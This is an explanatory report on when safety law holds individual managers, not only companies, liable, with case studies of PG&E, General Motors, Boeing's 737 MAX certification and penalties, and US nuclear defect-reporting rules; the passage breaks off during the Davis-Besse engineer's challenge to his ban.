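# Personal liability of senior managers for safety failures and for pressure on safety staff

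## Why the law sometimes punishes the manager as well as the company

Personal liability is legal responsibility that falls on an individual, separately from any penalty on the company. Safety law usually targets the company first. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and, in many countries, commit crimes. Because people carry out all of a company's acts, courts need a rule for deciding whose acts count as the company's. In the United States, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). In English law, it is liable for what a senior manager does within the scope of his or her authority. Under both rules, a court can convict the company while everyone who works there goes uncharged. A smaller number of laws also make individual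 managers liable.

In November 2018 a wildfire destroyed most of Paradise, California. It started under a worn-out transmission tower belonging to Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a utility that serves 16 million people. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire* describes the hearing, at which the chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the plea as the judge read out the names of the dead. Johnson had joined PG&E about six months after the fire. The criminal fine was the maximum, $3.5 million. Prosecutors had considered charging individuals but decided that they lacked the evidence.

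A grand jury traced some of the decisions behind the fire. In 2007 a PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the same line, warning that it was about to fail. Officials allocated $200,000, and in 2009 they scrapped the work over the project manager's objections. The company went into bankruptcy and settled claims from this and other fires for $25.5 billion, but no court made the people who cancelled the repair pay anything. PG&E was also on probation when the fire started, after a 2016 conviction over a gas explosion that killed eight people, so convicting the company had not been enough to prevent the fire.

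### Why a fine on the company may not reach the manager

In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor Coffee (1981) traced who ends up paying a corporate fine. Shareholders pay first, through a lower share price, and then bondholders, whose loans become riskier. If the fine threatens the company's solvency, workers lose their jobs to cost-cutting, and where competition is weak the company may recover the money from its customers. The manager whose decision led to the fine bears these losses only as a shareholder or an employee, and may have left by then. The manager also keeps any bonus earned for shipping on time unless the contract lets the company take it back.

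The manager also weighs the fine against the risk of losing their own job. In Coffee's example, breaking the law carries a 40 percent risk that the authorities catch the company, which is too high for the crime to make sense for the company. But obeying the law carries a 50 percent risk that a middle manager misses a profit target and is fired. Since the company's conviction affects the manager only indirectly, the crime may look safer to the manager. Coffee admitted that the example was exaggerated and offered it as a description of an unhealthy company.

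Raising the fine helps only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, and the authorities catch 8 percent of such crimes, a fine would have to reach $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain, which is more than the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied the same reasoning to accidents. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making it safe, because its owners stand to lose $100 million at most.

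Even a company that pays for all the harm it causes, and so has every reason to discipline its staff, may be unable to punish them enough. The state may therefore need to punish individuals too. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain that a company can sack an employee, but the employee may find another job, and that it can sue only for assets it can find. The state can threaten jail if a criminal fine goes unpaid, which tends to make people pay.

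In one worked example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 percent if an employee takes no precautions and 1 percent if the employee takes them, which requires effort equivalent to $2,000. The precautions are worth taking because they cut the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The employee needs an expected return of $30,000 to take the job, and the company's heaviest penalty after an accident is to withhold the whole wage. To leave a careful employee with $30,000, the company must promise a wage of $32,323 if there is no accident. A careless employee on that wage expects 96 percent of it, or $31,030, and avoids the effort, so the employee is better off being careless despite the penalty.

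If the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the wage rises to $33,333 to compensate for the risk. The careful employee still expects $30,000, while the careless one now expects $28,000. The company's expected cost per employee, counting wages and liability, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. It falls to $37,000 if the state reduces the company's liability by the amount of the fine, as the two authors recommend. They argue that prison can be worth its cost if the threat of losing all of an employee's savings is not enough of a deterrent.

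The numbers are invented to show a mechanism, and it would take evidence to establish how real managers respond to such a threat. The model also assumes that one employee's care determines the outcome. In a large company, Coffee observed, head office sets the profit target and leaves the methods to the divisions, so the worst safety violations come almost entirely from lower levels of management while senior managers stay out of the details. A law that punishes only the person closest to the accident would not change that arrangement.

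The company's own liability still matters when the law punishes individuals. Coffee (2022) argues that fear of punishment does deter executives, but that prosecutors struggle to identify the senior ones responsible, and that the threat to the company gives it a reason to turn them in. US policy now relies on a similar bargain. Under rules the Department of Justice announced in March 2026, prosecutors will generally decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, which frees them to pursue the people responsible.

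### Pressure on safety staff, and findings that never reach the regulator

Safety staff are the employees or contractors whose job is to test, certify, audit or report on safety. Suppose an engineer must sign a certificate before a lift goes into service, but she has doubts about the brake. Her director tells her she will lose her place on the project unless she signs by Friday. US aviation law calls this kind of conduct interference, a term that covers threats, harassment and conflicting duties that affect the judgment of someone certifying safety.

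Withholding a safety-critical finding means not reporting a result that the law requires someone to report because it bears on serious harm. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* describes an example at General Motors. By the spring of 2012, engineers, supervisors and lawyers at the company knew that a faulty ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the front airbags. Carmakers had five days to report a safety defect, but General Motors told the regulator in February 2014, about 20 months late. Meanwhile, staff kept the internal inquiry "offline", outside the normal recall process, and dealers kept selling used cars with the switch under certificates of safety. In 2015 the company admitted the failure and forfeited $900 million in return for a deferred prosecution, which meant prosecutors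 would drop the charges if it kept its promises. Prosecutors charged no employee that day, according to the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*, but the investigation was still open.

A duty to report applies only once there is something to report, so a manager who pressures a tester into not recording a finding may never need to break that duty. The pressure need not be a threat. Coffee described engineers so attached to a project that they suppressed bad safety results themselves, and work groups that edited their data before passing it upward.

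### Four sanctions

*Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (Yates, 2015), a memorandum from the US deputy attorney general to federal prosecutors, lists the remedies available against people in corporate cases, from incarceration to debarment. Four of these remedies matter most for safety law.

Prison requires a criminal conviction, and therefore proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to the teaching site OpenCasebook, the threat of a financial penalty is limited by a person's wealth, so prison is particularly useful against people whom fines cannot deter. A civil penalty is a fine without a criminal conviction. It requires less proof than a conviction and leaves no criminal record.

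An industry ban bars a person from working in a regulated field or role. It closes the gap that Polinsky and Shavell found in dismissal, since the manager cannot take the same job at a competitor, and it keeps the person from making further decisions of the same type. Private lawsuits do not need a public official to bring them. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that harm to outsiders can lead both to direct claims against directors and officers and to derivative claims, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. In a derivative claim, shareholders usually allege that the directors or officers breached a duty owed to the company, such as the duty to take reasonable care.

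### What the manager knew

Laws grade fault by mental state, meaning what the person must have known or intended. For example, suppose a company sells home batteries. A laboratory test shows that the battery can catch fire in cold weather, and the law requires a report to the regulator. No report goes out, and a house burns down. The cases in the table differ only in what the head of the battery division knew.

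| Mental state | The head of the division |
|---|---|
| Wilful | Had read the result, knew that the law required a report, and decided against sending one |
| Knowing | Had read the result and knew that nobody had reported it, but did not know that the law required a report |
| Reckless | Had heard of a serious fire problem in the tests and chose not to open the file |
| Negligent | Had heard nothing, though a careful person in the job would have asked for the cold-weather results |
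| None (strict liability) | Had heard nothing, and a careful person in the job would not have found out either |

Statutes define terms such as "wilful" differently. In some laws it means a deliberate breach of a known duty, and in others it also covers reckless disregard, so the statute's definition matters more than the word itself.

The offences further down the table are easier to prove, but convictions for them are harder to justify. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that Congress meant to require some fault where the punishment and stigma are severe. Polinsky and Shavell give an economic reason for preferring negligence when the defendant is an employee. Under strict liability, taking care only lowers the chance of punishment, whereas under a negligence rule an employee who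 takes enough care avoids punishment altogether, so the same effort brings a bigger reward. Several of the laws on managers use a version of the negligence rule called the reasonable steps test, under which liability depends on whether the manager did what others could fairly expect to prevent the breach. The test relies on courts judging care correctly after the event.

The upper rows may also fail for a different reason when the product is an AI system. Petrin warns that such a system can cause harm that nobody at the company knew of or intended, so a rule that requires knowledge would hold no one liable.

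### Three ways to connect a manager to the breach

The most obvious ground for holding a manager liable is the manager's own conduct, such as the order in the battery case for the laboratory to keep quiet. It is also the hardest to prove. Yates told prosecutors that responsibility in large companies is spread across many people, that senior executives may be far removed from day-to-day conduct, and that investigators may have to reconstruct events from millions of documents. Prosecutors in the PG&E case considered charging individuals but did not.

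Other laws hold managers liable because of their position. The head of the battery division answers for the missing report because reporting was that person's responsibility, even if someone else buried the result. In two cases that Slabe cites, from 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they had committed the violation or known of it, though an officer could escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, deals with blurred lines of authority by basing liability on the authority a person held, but it risks convicting someone who ran a decent operation and had bad luck.

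A third group of laws relies on what the manager signed. If an officer must certify each year that the company has reported every fire test, a false certificate is itself a breach, and investigators know from the start who signed it. They may still have to prove that the officer knew it was false. Having to sign also gives the officer a personal reason to ask about the cold-weather results beforehand.

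### Who pays the manager's penalty

All of this assumes that the manager bears the penalty, but often the company does. Indemnification, in which a company pays a manager's fines, damages or legal costs, is widespread. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, allows it for legal costs, settlements, damages and fines if the manager acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company. In a criminal case, the manager must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can generally cover only the manager's legal costs, because otherwise it would be paying damages to itself.

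Directors' and officers' insurance, which companies buy for their leaders, covers some of the remaining costs, especially when the company is insolvent and cannot indemnify anyone. Policies normally exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but often only after a final judgment, so a manager who settles without admitting anything may keep the cover. Insurance against criminal fines is unenforceable in many places. Some statutes, such as the US law against bribing foreign officials, also forbid a company to pay a fine that a court has imposed on one of its officers or employees.

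In Polinsky and Shavell's example, if the company promised to repay the $100,000 fine, the employee would again be better off being careless. A company in their model would refuse, because repaying the fine raises its own costs. But real managers can ask for protection before they take the job, and senior managers have some say over what the company offers. Prison and industry bans are harder to pass on to the company. It can pay for lawyers to contest them and offer generous severance, but the manager still has to serve the sentence or leave the industry.

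## Aircraft certification after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which contains the US legal definition of interference. The Act created a fine for supervisors who pressure the employees certifying their company's aircraft. It also listed the safety information that a manufacturer must give to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and set penalties for people who lie about it.

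### How a manufacturer's own employees certify its aircraft

An airliner needs three approvals under section 44704 of the U.S. Code. A type certificate approves the design, and a production certificate allows the company to build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA may issue only if it finds that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in condition for safe operation. Boeing builds dozens of 737s a month, and each one must pass this last check.

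The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Qualified employees of a company such as Boeing certify aircraft on the government's behalf, on condition that they act independently of the company's commercial aims, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). These employees, known as unit members, inspect aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates, but Boeing pays their wages and decides who gets promoted. A unit member who refuses a certificate delays a delivery that the employer wants, and may work in the same building as the managers who want it.

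The FAA (2020) alleged that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units at Boeing's South Carolina plant reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. It also alleged that for part of that time, managers outside the programme put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) describes allegations that managers harassed staff to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and pushed them to inspect an aircraft that was not yet eligible. Boeing also allegedly declined to interview a unit manager for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure.

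The FAA proposed two penalties against Boeing totaling $1.25 million, including one of $184,522 for a separate episode with a 787-9 in February 2020. It announced none against the managers. The agency found that the unit members had not given in to pressure and had made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX was a redesign of an older 737, and the changes made its nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The following account is based mainly on orders of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, as summarised in Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022).

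Two Boeing employees told the FAA that MCAS could activate only at high speeds that airline pilots were unlikely to encounter. The FAA provisionally agreed that pilots switching from the older 737 needed only a short computer course, and that the manuals could leave out MCAS. This mattered to sales because longer simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

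Boeing then discovered that the aircraft also pitched up at lower speeds, and it extended MCAS's operating range to include the speeds of ordinary flights. When the two employees learned of the change, one of them wrote in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the SEC, neither told the FAA, and they later reminded the agency to delete MCAS from its report on pilot training, which airlines had to use to train their crews. In both crashes, bad data triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots had little time to respond.

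In this account, the FAA's own staff decided on the training without knowing a fact that people at Boeing knew, and nobody pressured a unit member. The Act therefore deals with pressure and withheld information in separate provisions.

### Section 44742: pressure on the people who certify

Section 44742 of the same title, as FindLaw publishes it, gives the FAA a general duty to keep trying to eliminate or minimise interference by ODA holders. Subsection (b) prohibits a supervisory employee of an ODA holder that manufactures transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners, from interfering with a unit member's authorised work.

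The prohibition applies only to supervisory employees of manufacturers that build whole airliners. A company cannot breach it, although the FAA can still penalise the company for the same events under its other rules. The prohibition covers a vice-president who threatens an inspector and, on its wording, a chief executive who does the same, but not a colleague of equal rank or a board member who is not an employee. Spirit AeroSystems made the 737's fuselages as a separate company until Boeing bought it in 2025, so its supervisors would probably not have been covered before then.

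Congress defined interference in two parts. Part (A) covers blatant or egregious statements or behaviour, such as harassment, beratement or threats, if a reasonable person would conclude that the aim was to improperly influence the unit member. The FAA therefore does not have to prove what the supervisor intended. Threatening to replace slow inspectors, as managers in South Carolina allegedly did, would clearly qualify. A manager who politely asks an inspector four times in one afternoon whether she is sure about a defect has put real pressure on her, but has probably not broken this law because the conduct is not blatant or egregious. Refusing someone a promotion interview after a complaint is harder to classify, since it is quiet and comes after the event.

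Part (B) covers the presence of other duties or activities that conflict with the unit member's authorised functions. For example, an inspector might also be responsible for getting ten aircraft to customers by the end of the quarter, so she misses her own target whenever she refuses a certificate. Part (B) applies even if nobody threatened her, spoke harshly to her or had bad intent. But the prohibition applies to an act, and part (B) describes a situation, so the FAA would presumably have to identify the supervisor who gave her the second job.

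Under subsection (c), a unit member must promptly report interference to a company office set up to receive such reports. That office must investigate and send the FAA the reported instances, its findings, a description of any company response, and any mitigating factors. A complaint about a manager therefore goes first to the manager's employer, which writes the account that the FAA receives.

The duty to report also carries a risk for the inspector. It is compulsory, unlike aviation's non-punitive schemes, which encourage people to report their own mistakes. The general penalty clause covers breaches of nearly every section in the same chapter of the Code, including the one that creates this duty. As the clause is worded, an inspector who gives in to a threat and tells nobody could face the same maximum fine as the supervisor who made the threat.

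### Section 44704(e): information the FAA must receive

Section 44704(e) requires the FAA to obtain safety-critical information from any company that holds or applies for a type certificate for an airliner, even where it has delegated the certification work. The list includes:

- the design, functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical function or changes the aircraft's flight path or speed;
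- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling fault that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- a safety assessment of these systems.

The first and fourth items describe MCAS, though not by name. The company must also disclose any new information or design change that would materially alter its earlier submissions. Boeing made no such disclosure when it widened the speed range of MCAS. The FAA must reassess new systems at several milestones during certification and ensure that flight manuals describe any MCAS-type system and tell crews what to do when it fails.

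A company that knowingly breaks these rules is liable for up to $1 million per violation. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it, how culpable it was, its past violations and its size.

The rule for individuals is different. If someone acting for the company knowingly makes a false statement about any item on the list, the FAA must revoke that person's airline transport pilot certificate, the licence airline captains need, and may also impose a civil penalty. For a pilot, revocation works as a partial industry ban because it ends a career in the cockpit but still allows an office job at a manufacturer.

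The penalty for false statements, a fine and the loss of a pilot's licence, would fit a company pilot who briefs the FAA, as Mark Forkner did when he was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. It fits other people badly. An engineer without a pilot's licence who lied to the FAA would face only the fine. The penalty also applies only to false statements, while the duty to disclose belongs to the company, so it would not reach a director who told engineers not to mention a design change but never spoke to the FAA.

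### What a supervisor could be fined

Section 44742 makes interference subject to the general penalty clause, section 46301(a)(1) of the U.S. Code. The maximum is $75,000 per violation, or $1,100 for an individual or a small business. By comparison, a passenger who tampers with a smoke alarm in an aircraft lavatory is liable for up to $2,000 under section 46301(b).

Inflation adjustments have slightly raised the limit for individuals. The Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, increased it from $1,771 to $1,828 in *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts 2024* (2023), and then to $1,875 for 2025, according to the table that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. DOT lists these amounts under its economic rules for aviation, but they adjust the same paragraph that section 44742 cites, so the limit for a supervisor should be the same. The limit did not rise in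 2026 because a government shutdown kept officials from producing the October 2025 inflation data, and OMB told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts.

A supervisor who makes one threat on one day therefore faces a penalty of at most $1,875. Each day a violation continues counts separately, so a supervisor who left an inspector with conflicting duties for 30 days could owe $56,250. The law also counts each flight involving a violation. The FAA might argue that this includes every flight by an aircraft that an inspector approved under threat, but the text is unclear about whether those flights involve the supervisor's violation or only the aircraft's defect.

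Another paragraph of section 46301 sets a maximum of $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, for individuals who breach most sections of the chapter containing section 44742, including that section. The FAA has some basis for claiming this larger sum, because the Act preserves its authority to enforce other laws against individuals. However, Congress cited the paragraph with the smaller figure for section 44742. For false statements under section 44704(e), it cited section 46301 as a whole, so the $10,000 limit seems more likely to apply to those statements.

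The FAA can itself impose a penalty of up to $100,000 on an individual, after notice and a hearing, but must go to a federal court for more. It needs to prove its case only on the balance of the evidence. It must begin any civil action within two years of the violation unless it has good cause for delay.

| Breach | Company's maximum | Individual's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a unit member | $75,000 per violation, under the FAA's other rules | $1,875 per violation |
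| Knowingly withholding safety-critical information | $1 million per violation | None in section 44704(e) |
| Knowingly making a false statement about that information | $1 million per violation, if the company also breaks its duty to disclose | Loss of an airline transport pilot certificate, and a fine under section 46301 |
| Knowingly presenting an aircraft that does not match the approved design | $1 million per aircraft | None in section 44704(d) |

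A company's basic maximum penalty is 40 times an individual's. A $1,875 penalty is unlikely to have much influence on a manager whose bonus or job depends on a delivery date, and section 44742 does not stop the employer from reimbursing it. The manager may worry more that the company will have to describe the incident to the FAA.

The FAA has stronger powers over people who hold its licences. When a pilot, flight engineer, mechanic or repairman appeals against a fine, the National Transportation Safety Board can replace the fine with a suspension or revocation of the licence. A production executive usually has no such licence, and nothing in sections 44742, 44704 or 46301 lets the FAA bar that executive from the industry.

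The FAA can also put more pressure on companies than any fine can. It took back Boeing's authority to certify individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and did not return it until July 2026, according to Infobae. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited Boeing's production to 38 a month, a cap that lasted until October 2025.

### The test pilot and the chief executive

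The Act came too late to apply to the people involved with MCAS, so the authorities had to use general laws on fraud and securities. In 2021, prosecutors indicted Forkner on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud, which is fraud carried out through electronic communications. The Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that Forkner found out about the change to MCAS in November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the FAA group that was deciding on pilot training. It alleges that this also deprived airlines of information they needed before paying Boeing tens of millions of dollars. Each count of wire fraud carried up to 20 years in prison.

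Only the wire fraud counts remained when the case reached the jury in March 2022, and the jurors acquitted Forkner in less than two hours. Prosecutors had relied on his messages to colleagues, especially one in which he said he had unknowingly misled the regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, and described him as a scapegoat for Boeing and the FAA. According to FLYING, one juror thought the affair was more a corporate and regulatory failure of communication, and Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

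Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, which was hard to prove here. At Boeing, one group changed the software and someone else described it to the regulator, so the person who made the statement could plausibly say he did not know it was wrong. Section 44704(e) would not solve this problem, because it also applies only to knowing falsehoods.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, paid $1 million over a charge about what he told investors. In mid-November 2018, after the first crash, he learned that an internal safety board had found MCAS to be an "airplane safety issue" that Boeing needed to fix. By 20 November, Boeing's share price had fallen by more than 11 percent. Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending too much time on defence, and suggested removing the planned redesign of MCAS from a draft press release. The final version,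 released on 27 November, pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, did not mention MCAS, and assured the public that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown.

In April 2019, about six weeks after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through the certification process. By then Boeing's lawyers had found an internal chat about misleading the regulators and had told him about it. The SEC (2022) charged both Muilenburg and Boeing with negligently misleading investors. Boeing paid $200 million, and neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted or denied the findings.

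The SEC had to show only negligence, so its case was much easier to bring than the one against Forkner. Muilenburg's fine was more than 500 times what section 44742 allows for a single act of interference. However, he was fined for misleading people who bought Boeing's securities, and the SEC could not have brought this charge if he had made no public statement about the aircraft.

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, alleging that the board had set up no system for reporting on aircraft safety and had ignored a warning sign. The directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021. In August 2026, the court dismissed a similar suit over the Alaska Airlines accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

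### How the criminal case against Boeing ended

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, on the basis that two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deferred prosecution agreement, part of a settlement worth $2.5 billion. But fourteen months later the jury acquitted Forkner, the only employee to stand trial.

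In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine and another $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

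Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing if the case went to trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for the flying public's safety, but concluded that the law did not allow him to refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

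Some of the families appealed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law on victims' rights required, and that this law gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

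### The inspector who refused to sign

On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had identified hundreds of breaches of the quality system at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle and at Spirit's plant in Kansas, and Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates. The FAA also found that an ODA unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee outside the ODA programme had then pressed the member to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

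The FAA said it had used its maximum authority to impose civil penalties. Boeing paid the fine in full in January 2026, but this became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an inquiry into Boeing's safety record, had called the fine inadequate and said Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business.

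This looks like the situation Congress had in mind when it wrote section 44742, and it came nearly three years after the Act. Yet the FAA's announcement lists no penalty for the employee who applied the pressure. It does not identify that person as a supervisor, and section 44742 applies only to supervisors. It also does not describe the pressure in enough detail to judge whether it was blatant or egregious. If every condition had been met, the maximum for a single violation would have been $1,771 or $1,828, depending on when it occurred, because DOT's increases apply only to later violations. The two-year limit on civil action expired no later than February 2026, so a new case against the employee would need a good reason for the delay.

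It is unclear whether the FAA has fined anyone else under section 44742. Public reports are a poor guide, since Boeing's payment of $3.1 million went unreported for about eight months and a fine of $1,875 on a single manager could easily go unnoticed.

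## Nuclear power: the duty to report defects and the ban on punishing those who raise them

US nuclear law requires individual executives, as well as companies, to make sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is told about serious defects. In aviation, only the manufacturer has a duty to disclose a dangerous design. Two other nuclear rules cover people who deliberately break safety requirements and companies that punish workers for raising concerns. The NRC has used these rules against named managers, but two who contested their bans, one issued in 2006 and the other in 2020, won.

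### Who must report, and who can be punished

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 (*Compliance with safety regulations* in the U.S. Code) applies to any director or "responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a nuclear facility. Title 10, Part 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), implements the section and defines a responsible officer as a president, vice-president or anyone else with executive authority over the regulated work.

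The duty begins when such a person obtains information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of NRC rules relating to such a hazard. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces public protection. The executive need not report if he or she actually knows that the NRC has already received written notice.

An executive who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report is liable for a civil penalty. The Atomic Energy Act caps it at $100,000 per violation per day, or about $372,000 after adjustment for inflation, almost 200 times the maximum an aviation supervisor faces for interference. A wilful breach can also be a crime. An executive who receives an alarming test result but doesn't understand it may have broken the duty without owing a penalty, because the penalty depends on what the person understood.

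The deliberate misconduct rule, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to people at any level, including employees of plant operators and their contractors. It prohibits them from intentionally doing or omitting anything they know would put the company in breach of an NRC requirement, and from deliberately giving the NRC false information that matters to its decisions. When the NRC adopted the rule in 1991, it expected to use the rule only in "a very few significant or egregious cases" and said that people who made honest mistakes had nothing to fear.

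The employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, prohibits discrimination against workers who raise nuclear safety concerns or take part in official proceedings. It applies to the operator, licence applicants and contractors, but not to individual managers. To punish a manager for retaliation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must therefore also prove deliberate misconduct (NRC, 2021).

| Rule | Who is liable | What the NRC must show about the person's mind |
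|---|---|---|
| Section 206 and Part 21 | Directors and responsible officers, and the company | An individual knowingly and consciously failed to report |
| Deliberate misconduct (50.5) | Any individual working for an operator or contractor | The person actually knew that the conduct would cause a breach |
| Employee protection (50.7) | The company | Nothing about a particular manager's knowledge, but the worker's concerns must have contributed to the punishment |

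Part 21's personal fine applies only to executives whom the deliberate misconduct rule does not cover. Under Part 21, an operating plant's event reports to the NRC also meet its executives' duty to report under section 206. The personal duty to report therefore matters most at the firms that design and supply parts.

### How long a defect can take to reach the regulator

Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer completes a report on 1 March showing that the seals the company has delivered do not match the customer's specification. Under Part 21, this is a deviation, and the company has 60 days, until 30 April, to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by that date, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will end. A supplier that lacks the expertise to do the evaluation must tell its customers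 within five working days of reaching that conclusion, so that they can do it.

If the company concludes on 30 April that the seals are dangerous, it has five working days, until 7 May, to inform a director or responsible officer. That person must notify the NRC by fax or telephone within two days and in writing within 30. The NRC may therefore first hear of the defect on 9 May, 69 days after the engineer finished the report, even if everyone meets their deadlines.

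The executive may ask someone else to notify the NRC but remains responsible for doing so. The written report must name the person informing the NRC and give the date the company obtained the information, which helps investigators establish who knew what and when.

The 60 days start only at "discovery", which Part 21 defines as the completion of the first document identifying the problem. A manager can therefore delay the start by persuading the engineer not to write that document. The executive's own duty to report arises as soon as he or she has the information, even if only from a conversation, but an executive whom nobody tells has no such duty.

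### Davis-Besse: what the NRC was not told

In August 2001, after engineers found cracks at similar reactors, the NRC asked operators about the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC was prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, replied in a series of letters that overstated how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. Boric acid deposits from the cooling water had hidden parts of the lid. The NRC allowed the plant to keep running until mid-February 2002.

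In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water there.

The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and accepted that the government could prove company employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

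Prosecutors charged three people over the letters: Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer; David Geisen, the manager of design engineering; and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had helped prepare them. In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen of three counts and acquitted Cook. Another jury convicted Siemaszko in 2008. Geisen and Siemaszko each received three years' probation, which for Geisen included four months of home confinement. Geisen was also fined $7,500 and Siemaszko $4,500.

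The NRC's staff also took action against both engineers under the deliberate misconduct rule. In April 2005 the NRC issued an order against Siemaszko for false statements, to take effect only at the end of any hearing. The NRC's *David Geisen; Order Prohibiting Involvement in NRC-Licensed Activities (Effective Immediately)* (2006) banned Geisen for five years, starting at once. The staff's stated grounds included his knowledge of the lid's degraded condition, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006).

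Prosecutors wanted the NRC's proceedings to wait until the criminal trials were over. The commissioners, who head the agency, let Siemaszko's case wait, but in July 2006 they refused to pause Geisen's (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Memorandum and Order*, 2006). A delay would have harmed Geisen more because the ban already kept him from working in the industry.

### Why Geisen could be convicted but not banned

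Geisen challenged the ban before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges that hears disputes over the NRC's orders. The NRC staff had collected a year of another engineer's emails and memos about the condition of the lid, many of them copied to Geisen. Geisen had also signed the internal approval sheet for one of the company's letters. The argument against the staff was that receiving a message did not prove Geisen remembered it when he signed, and that there was no evidence he had discussed the lid with the engineer who wrote the messages.

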